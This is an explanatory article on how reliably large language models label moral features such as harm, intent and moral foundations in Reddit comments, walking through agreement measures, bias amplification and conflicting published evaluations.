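# How reliably language models extract moral features from online comments, and whether they exaggerate human biases

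## What moral features are and how their labels are checked

Psychologists and social scientists want to measure how often people arguing about right and wrong online mention harm, whether they think someone acted on purpose, and whom they blame. They first have to turn each comment into data. A moral feature is a morally relevant property of the text, recorded in a fixed field, such as "harm mentioned: yes" or "intent: deliberate". Researchers call assigning these features labelling, or annotation, and a person who does it an annotator.

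Researchers used to rely on annotators to label moral features by hand, or on programs that counted words from a list. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a growing share of this labeling because they can process far more comments than any team of people can read.

How well a model labels the morality in someone else's text is a different question from how it judges when a user asks it to decide for itself, though the two are easily confused. A model might correctly report that a commenter blames the husband, then blame the wife when asked for its own verdict. Most published tests of either ability used models from 2024 and 2025, which developers have since replaced with stronger ones, so a result is hard to interpret without the model's name.

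### One comment as a record

Much of the material comes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where a user (the original poster, or OP) describes a conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with a short verdict code and, usually, their reasons. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) lists five codes: YTA ("You're the Asshole", the poster is at fault), NTA ("Not the Asshole"), ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here"), NAH ("No Assholes Here") and INFO (the story lacks an important detail). After 18 hours, a bot attaches the code from the highest-scored comment to the post as the official verdict.

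Suppose a man posts that he sold his late father's guitar to cover overdue rent, without telling the younger brother who played it. A commenter, as invented as the post, replies: "YTA. I get it, I've been behind on rent and it's terrifying. But you knew what that guitar meant to him and you waited until he was at work. He's heartbroken, and half of it was his anyway." A labeller might produce this record:

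| Field | Value | Supporting words | Inference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm mentioned | yes, to the brother | "heartbroken" | hardly any |
| Intent | deliberate | "you knew", "you waited until he was at work" | a good deal |
| Empathy for the poster | yes | "I get it, I've been behind on rent" | hardly any |
| Fairness | yes | "half of it was his" | some; the word "fair" never appears |
| Blame | the poster | "YTA" | none |

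Intent is harder to label. The commenter thinks the poster knew the guitar mattered and chose when to act, but probably doesn't think he wanted to hurt his brother. If the field offers only "deliberate" and "accidental", the labeller still has to choose one.

The codes that commenters use to assign blame cover both the poster and the other party. In the prompt that *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used to ask models for their own verdicts, NTA means that the poster is not to blame and the other party is, while NAH means that neither is. Researchers often merge the codes. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, count seven, including "would be" versions of YTA and NTA. They leave out INFO and merge the rest into two groups according to whether the poster is to blame. This grouping suits a study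 of how commenters treat posters, but it discards what the commenter thought of the other party.

A field such as "harm" has a deeper ambiguity, because it could record three different things. It could record what the commenter says, which is that the brother is heartbroken, or what happened in the story, where the brother might not have minded and asked for half the money. It could also record the labeller's own opinion, perhaps that selling a guitar doesn't seriously harm anyone. Unless the instructions specify which to record, two labellers can disagree even if both have read the text correctly.

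Real records have this problem too. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to label each comment from the forum with nine fields. Four yes-or-no fields record whether the commenter sees harm, intent, empathy or apology in the poster's conduct. The other five rate the comment itself from 1 to 5 on its justification, ethical grounding, deliberation, fairness and freedom from biased language. So "fairness" here is the labeller's opinion of how even-handed the commenter is, whereas in the guitar record it means that the commenter raised a point about fair shares.

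The meaning of "empathy" also differs between papers. Munir and colleagues derive verdicts from rules that treat empathy as something the poster showed, or failed to show, after causing harm. Hou and colleagues ask whether the commenter shows warmth towards the poster or an understanding of the poster's experience. The guitar comment would probably get a "no" under Munir and colleagues' rules and a "yes" under Hou and colleagues' definition, and both answers would be right. Even with a single definition, two graduate students who tried out Hou and colleagues' instructions disagreed, mainly over comments that sympathised with someone other than the poster. The researchers therefore added a worked example to the model's prompt, in which a commenter sympathises with a 14-year-old girl with an eating disorder but only condemns the older sister who wrote the post, so the correct empathy score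 is zero.

Reviewers checked 400 of Munir and colleagues' records and accepted 81%. In 7% of the comments, the model had wrongly attributed something to the poster. The acceptance rate is encouraging, but the test was lenient. Accepting a plausible record is easier than independently writing the same one, and only one reviewer checked each record. The rate also covers the whole record, so it doesn't show whether the model misses harm or reports harm that isn't there. To find that out, researchers need labels that people made without seeing the model's.

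### Moral foundations theory and the Reddit corpus

Most comment collections with such labels take their categories from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed to explain why moral judgments differ across cultures and where they agree. As Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, summarise it, the theory sorts moral intuitions into five foundations:

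- care: protecting and nurturing others
- fairness: equal treatment and due reward
- loyalty: putting one's own group and its allies first
- authority: deference that holds a group together
- sanctity, also called purity: keeping the body and sacred things from contamination

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) illustrates care with a post expressing grief over children separated from their families at a border, and sanctity with one that calls marriage sacred. Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, so both kindness and cruelty fall under care. The theory classifies concerns but has no category for intent or blame. An annotator could label the guitar comment with care and fairness, but a reader could not tell from those labels who was at fault.

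Word lists do badly at finding moral foundations. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 140-word post that a list-based program tagged with authority because the word "refuse" appeared once. One popular list puts "father" under authority and "mother" under care. Building or testing a better method requires a large set of human labels. For Reddit, the usual source is the collection that Trager, Ziabari and colleagues assembled in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022).

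The corpus contains 16,123 English comments from 12 subreddits (Reddit forums). Of these, 4,821 are about US politics, 6,489 about French politics and 4,813 about everyday life, including 1,339 from r/AmItheAsshole. Because moral language is rare, Trager and colleagues drew about half the comments from the top 5% by similarity to a list of moral words. Moral language is therefore considerably more common in the corpus than on Reddit as a whole.

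Twenty-seven undergraduate research assistants trained as annotators for two months, and the five who did best on agreement and commitment labelled most of the corpus, with at least three people to a comment. As a group, the annotators leaned liberal and came from families richer than the American average. They marked six foundations, because a recent revision of the theory splits fairness into equality (similar outcomes for everyone) and proportionality (reward according to merit). They also had a label for "thin" morality, which covers bare approval or disapproval such as "John is a good man", and they noted whether a comment expressed its moral concern openly or by implication. For example, a fan who vows to stick with a team whether it wins or loses 10-0 expresses loyalty without using the word.

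Annotators were instructed to label the forum comments without reading the original posts, mostly because the posts are long. Their labels therefore cover only what a commenter says and what a reader can infer from the comment alone. An annotator who read only the guitar comment, for example, would not know who "him" was. A model that sees the whole thread and labels what happened in the story is doing a different task, so it will score lower against these labels.

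Annotators differ, often considerably, so researchers need a rule for combining their answers into a reference label against which to score a model. Trager and colleagues count a feature as present when at least half of a comment's annotators marked it. By that rule, 63% of the corpus has no moral content and 323 comments (2%) express purity. Nguyen and colleagues used an earlier release of 17,886 comments and counted a foundation as present when at least one annotator had marked it, which gave a figure of 9.8% for sanctity.

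### Measuring errors and agreement

Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is the share of all labels that match the reference. It is misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comments express purity. A labeller that always answers "no" is 98% accurate, though it finds none of the 20. A labeller that finds 15 of them but wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 comments is 94.6% accurate.

| Measure | Lazy labeller | Diligent labeller |
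|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 94.6% |
| Precision | undefined | 23% |
| Recall | 0% | 75% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| False negative rate | 100% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.34 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.96 | 0.89 |

A labeller that always gives the most common answer can beat more careful ones on accuracy, though the effect is smaller for verdicts. In *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021), 717,006 of the 1,260,818 comments with one of the four main codes carry NTA, so a program that always answered NTA would be right 57% of the time.

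The other measures reflect particular kinds of mistake. Precision is the share of the labeller's "yes" answers that are correct, here 15 out of 64. Recall is the share of comments with the feature that the labeller finds, here 15 out of 20, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of comments without the feature that the labeller wrongly marks "yes", here 49 out of 980. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and it is low whenever either of them is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of the labeller's success rates on comments with and without the feature, so the lazy labeller scores 50%, the same as would be expected from flipping a coin.

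Precision and F1 depend on how common the feature is, which matters when comparing studies. If the diligent labeller kept the same error rates but labelled 1,000 comments of which half express purity, it would find 375 of the 500 purity comments and raise 25 false alarms. Its precision would rise from 23% to 94%.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller says "yes", then kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe). It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Fleiss's kappa covers more than two annotators. Researchers use kappa to measure agreement between annotators, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* calls reliability, and agreement between a labeller and a trusted standard, which is called validity. Annotators who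 all overlook the same thing will agree with each other but still be wrong.

Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most cases, if both give one answer far more often than the other. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, yet kappa was 0.18, because both had said "fit" so often that chance alone would give 86% agreement. When the researchers altered the data so that the two answers were about equally common, but kept the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

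To remove this effect, researchers report a prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For two categories, it equals twice the observed agreement minus one, which gives 0.77 for the dogs in both versions of the data. But because the formula uses only observed agreement, it is just accuracy on a different scale, and the lazy labeller scores 0.96. The low kappa for the dogs reflected real disagreement, since the examiners agreed on only one of the eight dogs that at least one of them rejected. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting the adjusted figure alongside kappa, not in place of it.

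This caution applies to the Reddit corpus, where raw kappas are mostly low but adjusted ones look respectable. Skorski and Landowska report adjusted kappas from 0.64 for fairness to 0.83 for sanctity. Across the five foundations, the rarer the foundation in Nguyen and colleagues' count, the higher its adjusted kappa. Some of the apparent consensus about sanctity is therefore just annotators agreeing that it is absent from a comment.

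### What counts as bias amplification

All the measures so far treat mistakes alike, but bias is a tendency to err in a particular direction. Researchers usually detect it by comparing answers to two versions of an item that differ only in something that shouldn't affect the answer. The difference between the answers is the effect. Bias amplification means that a model shows a larger effect than people do on the same items, in the same direction. The size of the amplification is the model's effect minus the human effect.

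Suppose a set of comments all describe harm, and each has one version with a female victim and one with a male victim. People identify the harm in 60% of the comments about women and 55% of those about men, an effect of 5 points. Model A identifies it in 70% and 50%, an effect of 20 points, so it amplifies the human bias by 15 points. Model B identifies it in 40% and 35%. It is much less accurate and misses most of the harm, but its effect is also 5 points, so it doesn't amplify the bias. Model A misses slightly less harm overall than people do, so it would look best if only error rates were measured. If people had shown no gap, Model A's 20-point effect would be a new bias rather than an exaggerated human one, and would need a different explanation.

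Some results are harder to classify. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger preference for inaction in models than in people, which is amplification, and also a lean towards answering "no". For the second effect, 404 Media reported a gap between questions about doing something and questions about not doing it of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in four models, a difference of 5.2 to 29.1 points. This counts as amplification only if the 4.6 points reflect a small human bias in the same direction rather than noise, and Cheung told the outlet that people do not show the bias. The gap may also come from how researchers asked the questions, as Huang (2026) argues in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*.

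A model can also amplify a human effect simply by always giving the majority's answer. Suppose 55% of people blame the poster in one version of a story and 45% in the other. The model will blame the poster every time in the first version and never in the second, so a human difference of 10 percentage points becomes one of 100. Researchers cannot tell from this difference alone whether the model is giving the majority's answer or has a much stronger bias than anyone in the study.

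## Models that list moral features before a judgment is predicted

Researchers can study moral features for their own sake, or feed them to a second program that predicts how people would judge a case. The second approach appeals to them because they can see which features the language model listed and how much weight each one carries in the prediction. It also seems to test the features, since features unrelated to a case shouldn't help predict anyone's judgment of it.

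### How COMETH turns a sentence into a prediction

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, built a system of this kind called COMETH. They prepared 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying for self-interest. Each of 101 people, mostly French or Spanish, judged 50 scenarios by answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", so about 17 people judged each scenario.

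One scenario is "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." The published percentages are consistent with ten people supporting the farmer, four staying neutral and three blaming him.

COMETH first sorts the scenarios by action. A language model shortens each one to its core act, such as "shoots a stranger", and a standard clustering program groups acts with similar meanings. COMETH can then compare scenarios only with others involving the same kind of act, such as killing.

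It then splits each action into groups according to how people judged the scenarios, ignoring the text. To decide whether a scenario belongs in a group, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

D = Σ p(r) log [p(r) / q(r)]

The sum runs over the three possible answers. For each answer r, p(r) is the share of people who gave it for this scenario and q(r) is its share in the group. D is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. A scenario joins the nearest group if D is below 0.12 and otherwise starts a new one. COMETH also merges groups that have become nearly alike. The farmer's group has 59% support, 33% neutral and 8% blame. His scenario's D from that group is about 0.06, half the cutoff.

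The language model proposes features only after reading the groups. It writes five short features for each group, following instructions to describe the context and avoid moral words such as "unfair". It then answers yes or no for every feature in every scenario. For the farmer scenario, it answered yes to "rural barn", "late at night" and "armed attacker". The sentence mentions the barn and the hour but no armed attacker, unless that feature refers to the farmer.

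Finally, COMETH learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to score how well a scenario fits each group. The farmer scenario scored 1.02 for the correct group, 0.74 for the runner-up and −1.69 for the worst match, which convert to probabilities of about 38%, 28% and 3%. COMETH then predicts the most common answer in the most probable group. For the farmer scenario, that answer is "support", which matches the majority.

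### Sixty per cent against thirty

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matches the majority judgment in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when they asked the same language models for a judgment directly. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next 80B. All three have downloadable weights, and the first two are very small.

Much of that gap comes from answers in the wrong format. Llama often failed to reply with one of the three permitted words. On euthanasia, with one prompt, it failed every time, yet the detailed results give it a perfect match with people there, so they appear to count malformed answers as correct. Subtracting those answers leaves 16% for Llama, 28% for Mistral and 45% for Qwen, and the average of these is the 30% in the headline. Qwen never broke the format, so its results give the fairest comparison:

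| Action | Qwen asked directly | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| All six | 45% | 59% |

(Averages over five prompts for direct questions and three for COMETH.)

The overall gain is 14 points, but COMETH did worse than prompting the language model directly for half of the actions. COMETH also had an advantage over direct prompting because it learned from people's answers to other scenarios. It learned the weights with two scenarios held out at a time, but the language model seems to have proposed the features after reading all 50 scenarios, sorted by how people had judged them. Some of its features for stealing, such as "firewood from neighbor" and "toys from peers", look like descriptions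 of a single scenario.

The features also account for most of COMETH's lost accuracy. In about 90% of scenarios, the majority judgment matches the most common answer in the scenario's group, so a program that always chose the right group would score about 90%. K-means clustering, a much simpler way of forming the groups, does equally well on this measure.

Even the first step, sorting by action, depended heavily on the prompt. Morlat and colleagues scored it with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two groupings agree beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). The score ranged from 0.43 to 0.90 across three models and five prompts. Llama scored 0.79 when asked for the "main act" but 0.43 when asked for a single word, because one word can leave out what distinguishes an action. For a doctor performing euthanasia, Llama answered "Administer", which could also describe giving a vaccine.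 When the researchers skipped the language model and clustered the original sentences, the score rose to 0.98. They point out that their scenarios have very uniform wording, unlike Reddit comments.

### Where the idea came from

The approach dates from 2023, when Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum, in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, proposed using language models as "automatic feature extractors" for models of human moral thinking. They tested it on MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 scenarios about when people may break a rule. In one, someone who is about to vomit jumps the queue for a bathroom. Their method beat the previous best F1 score by 20 points.

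They also tested whether the features the language model called important affected its verdicts. They wrote versions of the scenarios in which those features varied, and asked the model for its own verdict on each. If a model lists the urgency of the person's need as important but gives the same verdict however urgent the need is, its list doesn't explain its judgment. This is a good test of the model's explanation of its own verdicts, but it can't show whether people care about the same features, or whether the model identifies them correctly in a text.

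The advantage over direct questions was smaller in the follow-up, *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024), which used GPT-4. In one version, GPT-4 listed the features that mattered across a set of scenarios, chose a scale for each and rated every scenario, and the researchers fitted a regression from those ratings to people's judgments. In two others, the features came from earlier psychological studies. The three versions scored between 83.6 and 84.3 on F1, compared with 83.2 when GPT-4 was asked directly. Features helped much more in predicting what share of people would accept an action, cutting the average error from 0.29 to 0.10. A direct answer tends to be all or nothing, which adds little error when the target is a yes or a no but a lot when it is a percentage.

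### Reasons and values in real comments

Researchers were extracting reasons from r/AmItheAsshole before they could prompt a model for them. In *Morality in The Mundane*, Xi and Singh (2024) trained a neural network to predict whether a comment judged the poster to be in the wrong (YTA) or not (NTA), and extracted the words that most influenced the prediction. In a comment telling a poster "you have surprisingly low empathy", for example, "low empathy" points to YTA. They used a list of words linked to the moral foundations to steer the network towards morally loaded terms. They then grouped the extracted words by meaning and compared the groups across 51,803 posts. In disputes about work, comments to female posters were more likely to contain words expressing anger or egoism.

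Xi and Singh couldn't check the extracted words against human answers, because nobody had marked the real reasons in these comments. A word can also predict a verdict without being the reason for it. For example, commenters who blame the poster may swear more.

A language model can name a reason even when no single word in the comment expresses it. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues gave GPT-4o 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, each with the comment it replied to, and asked for up to three keywords explaining the upvotes. After merging similar keywords, partly by hand, they had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Many are not moral values, including the two most widespread, humour and being relatable. GPT-4o found humour in 6,785 of the comments.

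Two annotators checked the keywords for 160 comments and found that 77% of the keywords described something present in the comments. This measures precision, not recall, and it doesn't show that the values are why people upvoted the comments. GPT-4o extracted values only from popular comments, so jokes, for example, may be just as common among comments that nobody upvoted.

Munir and colleagues also predicted verdicts from features, but used fixed rules instead of learned weights. For each of 600 divisive posts, a program combined the commenters' views on harm, intent, empathy and apology, giving more weight to comments that GPT-5.1 had rated as well reasoned. The program treats the four features separately, so this amounts to a weighted vote on each. The verdict is then NTA if there was no harm and YTA if the harm was intentional. If the harm was accidental, the verdict is NAH if the poster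 showed empathy or apologised, and ESH otherwise.

The resulting verdicts differed from the forum's in 62% of cases, and human evaluators agreed with 86% of them. But all four fields describe the poster. On the forum, ESH means that the other party is also at fault, whereas under these rules a poster can receive it merely for failing to apologise after an accident. So the rules must cause some of the disagreement with the forum, even if GPT-5.1 labelled every comment perfectly.

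### Finding what matters among what doesn't

COMETH's scenarios contain little besides the morally relevant facts, as is normal in the field. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found only one in which models had to pick out what mattered from a raw stream of information. About a third tested moral sensitivity, defined as the ability to identify and weigh the relevant features of a case, but some did so only indirectly, by changing a scenario and checking whether the verdict changed.

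In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), six models and a group of ordinary people listed the morally relevant features of 12 published scenarios. Then 590 raters compared the lists in pairs without being told which came from a model. Four of the models (GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) did better than the people, and the other two did about as well as the people.

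The researchers then repeated the test with 12 unpublished scenarios that avoided morally loaded words and buried the important facts among trivial ones. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), the longer version of the paper, includes all 12. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it would suit a rescue cat. It's a warm day, a train passes and dogs bark. Boxes cover the floors, and three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He rejects the home and tells his boss what he saw, but she tells him to keep it to himself. The story never uses the word "neglect", so the reader has to notice that the children may need help more than the cat does.

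On these new scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the people, and no model did better. Claude's performance dropped the most. The researchers' statistical model implies that a rater would prefer Claude's list to the human one 53% of the time on the published scenarios, but 41% on the new ones.

The reversal has several possible causes. The models may have seen the published scenarios in training, and the new ones differed in wording as well as in clutter. The raters also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. In both rounds the researchers picked the best human answer for each scenario, which was harder for the models to beat than a typical person's answer. Because raters chose the better of two lists, the results don't give a false negative rate. Professional philosophers did no better than the other people, so the raters may not have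 been rewarding moral insight alone.

How much this matters for labelling depends on the text. A commenter who writes "half of it was his anyway" has already picked out a fact and presented it as a reason, so the labeller only has to recognise it. The original post is much more like Ethan's story, because a model labelling what happened in it has to pick out the morally relevant facts itself. These results suggest that models from 2024 and early 2025 were worse at this than tests on tidy scenarios implied.

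Irrelevant text can also change a model's own verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short unrelated stories, such as one about a foul smell, in the instructions before 250 posts from the forum. Unpleasant stories made the small model Gemma 3 4B give ESH about 7 percentage points more often than it did without a story. They had no significant effect on the verdicts of GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

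### What better prediction proves

The program that learns COMETH's weights never uses the names of the features. If someone renamed "armed attacker" as "feature 17", every prediction would stay the same. Good predictions therefore show that the yes and no answers carry information about how people judge, but not that a feature's name fits the scenarios marked "yes".

The language model may have answered "yes" to "armed attacker" for the farmer's scenario because a stranger approaching at night sounds threatening. If it does this consistently, the feature measures how threatening a scenario sounds, which could well predict support for the person who shoots. But a researcher who used the "yes" answers to count how often people write about armed attackers would get the wrong number.

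The problem in the farmer example also appears in one about a father who steals food to feed his starving children. The language model answered yes to "food for family" and "urgent need", but also to six features that the sentence doesn't support: "during disaster", "from neighbors", "from warehouses", "fruit from stall", "snacks from cafeteria" and "winter essentials". Morlat and colleagues present these answers as consistent with what a person would say, which is hard to accept.

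Accurate features can also make predictions worse. Some MoralExceptQA scenarios are about whether a man may damage his neighbour's property for money, and one feature is the cost of repairing the damage. Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-4 estimated this cost well, while people often overestimated it. People judge the case by the cost they imagine, so their own estimates predict their judgments better. Across the whole set, psychological models reached an F1 of 88.3 with feature values from people and 84.3 with values from GPT-4.

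Researchers who study the inside of language models face a similar naming problem when they look for internal components, also called features, that change a model's answer to a moral question. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, 2026) found that, across 14 models, the features it located responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt and much less to what the prompt was about. "Moral feature" is therefore a misleading name for them, even though they do affect the answer.

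Researchers can check whether a model's labels describe a text by comparing them with people's labels, as several teams have done with the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. They can also edit the text and see whether the labels change. For example, the model's answer for "armed attacker" should change if the stranger in the farmer's story carries a lantern instead of a rifle.

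## Two opposite findings on harm and fairness in the same Reddit comments

In 2025 two researchers tested language models against the human labels in the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus and then, in a second paper, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, concluded that models systematically miss moral content. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, later the same year, they concluded that models miss much less of it than people do and typically rank in the top quarter of annotators. Both papers used nearly 17,900 comments from the corpus, and both tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. These are its error rates in percent, with harm falling under care:

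| Foundation | False negatives, *The Moral Gap* | False negatives, *Beyond Human Judgment* | False positives, *The Moral Gap* | False positives, *Beyond Human Judgment* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6 | 5.3 | 19.2 | 15.2 |
| Fairness | 49.3 | 12.3 | 20.1 | 27.2 |
| Loyalty | 53.5 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 16.5 | 14.4 | 17.2 |
| Sanctity | 69.5 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 9.5 |

The biggest difference between the two tests was the reference label, and Claude probably behaved much the same in both. The figures in *The Moral Gap* imply that it flagged fairness in about 30% of the comments. Those in *Beyond Human Judgment* imply about 33%, if one comment in ten really expresses fairness.

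### One annotator's mark or most of them

*The Moral Gap* counts a foundation as present if any annotator marked it, which matters because the annotators often disagreed. For fairness, the adjusted kappa was 0.64, meaning that two annotators gave the same answer about 82% of the time, and most of those answers were "no". On whether a comment expresses any foundation, the adjusted kappa was 0.38, meaning that they agreed 69% of the time, compared with 50% if they had flipped coins.

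In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) compared each annotator's labels with the majority label of the others on comments about everyday life. The annotators' average F1 was 0.73 for care, 0.53 for fairness and 0.29 for sanctity. One annotator left most of the moral comments unmarked. Some of this disagreement is deliberate, because Trager and colleagues had asked the annotators to be consistent but not to give up their own view just to agree with others.

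With annotators like these, the rule for combining their answers largely determines how common a foundation appears to be:

| Foundation | Marked by any annotator | Marked by at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 26% | 13% |
| Fairness | 31% | at most 14% |
| Sanctity | 10% | 2% |

(The left column follows from the error rates in *The Moral Gap*. The right column comes from Trager and colleagues' counts for a slightly smaller release. They counted equality and proportionality separately, and some comments have both.)

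In roughly half of the comments that *The Moral Gap* counts as expressing care, and about four-fifths of those it counts as expressing sanctity, most annotators did not see that moral foundation. Each time a model agrees with this majority, the paper counts a false negative.

The effect can be large enough to make a perfect labeller appear to miss most comments about fairness. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments really express fairness, and three annotators working independently each miss 40.9% of those comments and wrongly flag 9.4% of the others, the human averages in *Beyond Human Judgment*. About 93 of the 100 comments about fairness will get at least one flag, and so will about 231 of the other 900. The any-annotator rule therefore counts 324 comments as expressing fairness, or 32%, close to the 31% in the corpus. A labeller that flagged exactly the right 100 comments would match only 93 of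 the 324, so its false negative rate would be 71%.

The any-annotator rule is still defensible because people often express moral concerns indirectly, and the one annotator who notices such a concern may be right. But a high false negative rate under this rule can mean either that the model misses subtle moral language or that one annotator read the comments unusually.

### Estimating the truth and the errors together

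*Beyond Human Judgment* uses a version of the Dawid–Skene method, named after two statisticians. It treats the true answer for each comment as unknown and estimates it together with every annotator's error rates. A mark from someone who rarely flags fairness wrongly then counts for more than a mark from someone who flags it everywhere. For each comment, the method calculates

Pr(truth is k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k) × θ₂(k) × θ₃(k) …

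Here k is either "present" or "absent", and π(k) is the share of all comments for which k is the true answer. Each θ(k) is the chance that a particular annotator would give the answer they did if k were true. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the two results to add up to 1.

Suppose 10% of comments express fairness, and three invented annotators have these habits:

- Ana finds 60% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.
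- Ben finds 60% and wrongly flags 5%.
- Cleo finds 80% and wrongly flags 30%.

Only Ana marks a comment as expressing fairness. The probability that a comment expresses fairness, Ana marks it, and Ben and Cleo miss it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0048. The probability that it doesn't express fairness, Ana marks it wrongly, and the other two correctly leave it unmarked is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.0120. The probability that Ana is right is therefore 0.0048 / (0.0048 + 0.0120), or 29%. If only Cleo had marked the comment, the same calculation would give 5%.

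| Who marked fairness | Any-annotator rule | At-least-half rule | Dawid–Skene probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | absent | absent | 0.5% |
| Only Cleo | present | absent | 5% |
| Only Ana | present | absent | 29% |
| Ben and Cleo | present | present | 59% |
| Ana and Ben | present | present | 92% |
| All three | present | present | 99% |

Nobody knows the error rates beforehand. The classic procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and calculates how often each annotator disagrees with it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probabilities of the true answers, uses the probabilities to recalculate the error rates, and repeats this until the numbers barely change. Skorski and Landowska's program instead adjusts all the numbers together in small steps until it finds the most probable combination. It also starts with a weak assumption that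 annotators are right more often than wrong. Without that assumption, the data would fit equally well if every true answer were reversed and every annotator were usually wrong.

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the annotators make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for this corpus because they all trained together. For example, if the training left them all inclined to overlook fairness that a comment only implies, the method will count three identical oversights as three separate pieces of evidence that fairness is absent. If a model then detected the implied fairness, its correct answer would be scored as a false positive.

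### How much the prompts matter

The prompts also differed. *Beyond Human Judgment* uses a short prompt that tells the model it is an expert in moral psychology and asks it to answer "true" or "false" for each of the five foundations. The researchers avoided wording that might push the model towards reporting more or less. Asking for step-by-step reasoning as well made no noticeable difference.

*The Moral Gap* describes its prompts without printing them, so readers can't compare the wording directly. But it does compare the simple prompt behind the figures at the start of this section with an engineered one, which instructed models to find more moral content and stressed that a comment can express several foundations. With the engineered prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's false negative rate fell from 31.6% to 25.6% for care, from 49.3% to 42.9% for fairness and from 69.5% to 60.5% for sanctity.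 Those drops are 6 to 9 points, while the two papers differ by 26 points on care, 37 on fairness and 62 on sanctity. Differences in prompts therefore probably explain only a small part of the disagreement.

The engineered prompt hardly improved Claude's labels overall, because false positives rose as false negatives fell. F1 changed by less than 0.02 for care, fairness and sanctity. The prompt had a stronger effect on the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which marked at least one moral foundation in 79% of the comments where no annotator had marked any.

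Prompts can also have the opposite effect, raising precision and lowering recall. Bulla and colleagues first had GPT-4 identify the foundations in a comment with a single prompt. They then tried two steps, asking whether the comment had any moral content and, if it did, which foundations it expressed. For fairness, the two-step version raised precision from 0.32 to 0.40 but lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.78.

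### Whether models really outrank the annotators

The favourable ranking in *Beyond Human Judgment* also has a weakness. The researchers added each model to the data as one more annotator before estimating the true labels, so the model's answers helped determine the labels it was scored against.

The comment that only Ana marked has a 29% probability of expressing fairness. If Claude joins the three annotators, with its reported error rates for fairness, that probability rises to 56% if Claude also flags the comment and falls to 6% if it doesn't. Claude's answer here decides whether the probability is above or below 50%, so Claude will probably be scored as correct either way.

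Each person's answers also influence the estimated truth, but less than Claude's do. On average, 3.4 of the six people labelled each Reddit comment, so a typical person labelled a little over half of the comments, while Claude labelled them all. The paper doesn't report how the models would rank if the truth were estimated from people's answers alone.

Bulla and colleagues avoided this problem. They left out one annotator at a time, built the reference label from the majority of the others, and scored both that annotator and the model against it. On everyday comments, GPT-4 with the two-step prompt reached an average F1 of 0.66 across the foundations, compared with 0.59 for the annotators. On fairness alone, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.53. The best annotator scored slightly higher than GPT-4 overall, 0.71 to 0.69. So even an older model did at least as well as a typical annotator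 when its own labels were not part of the reference.

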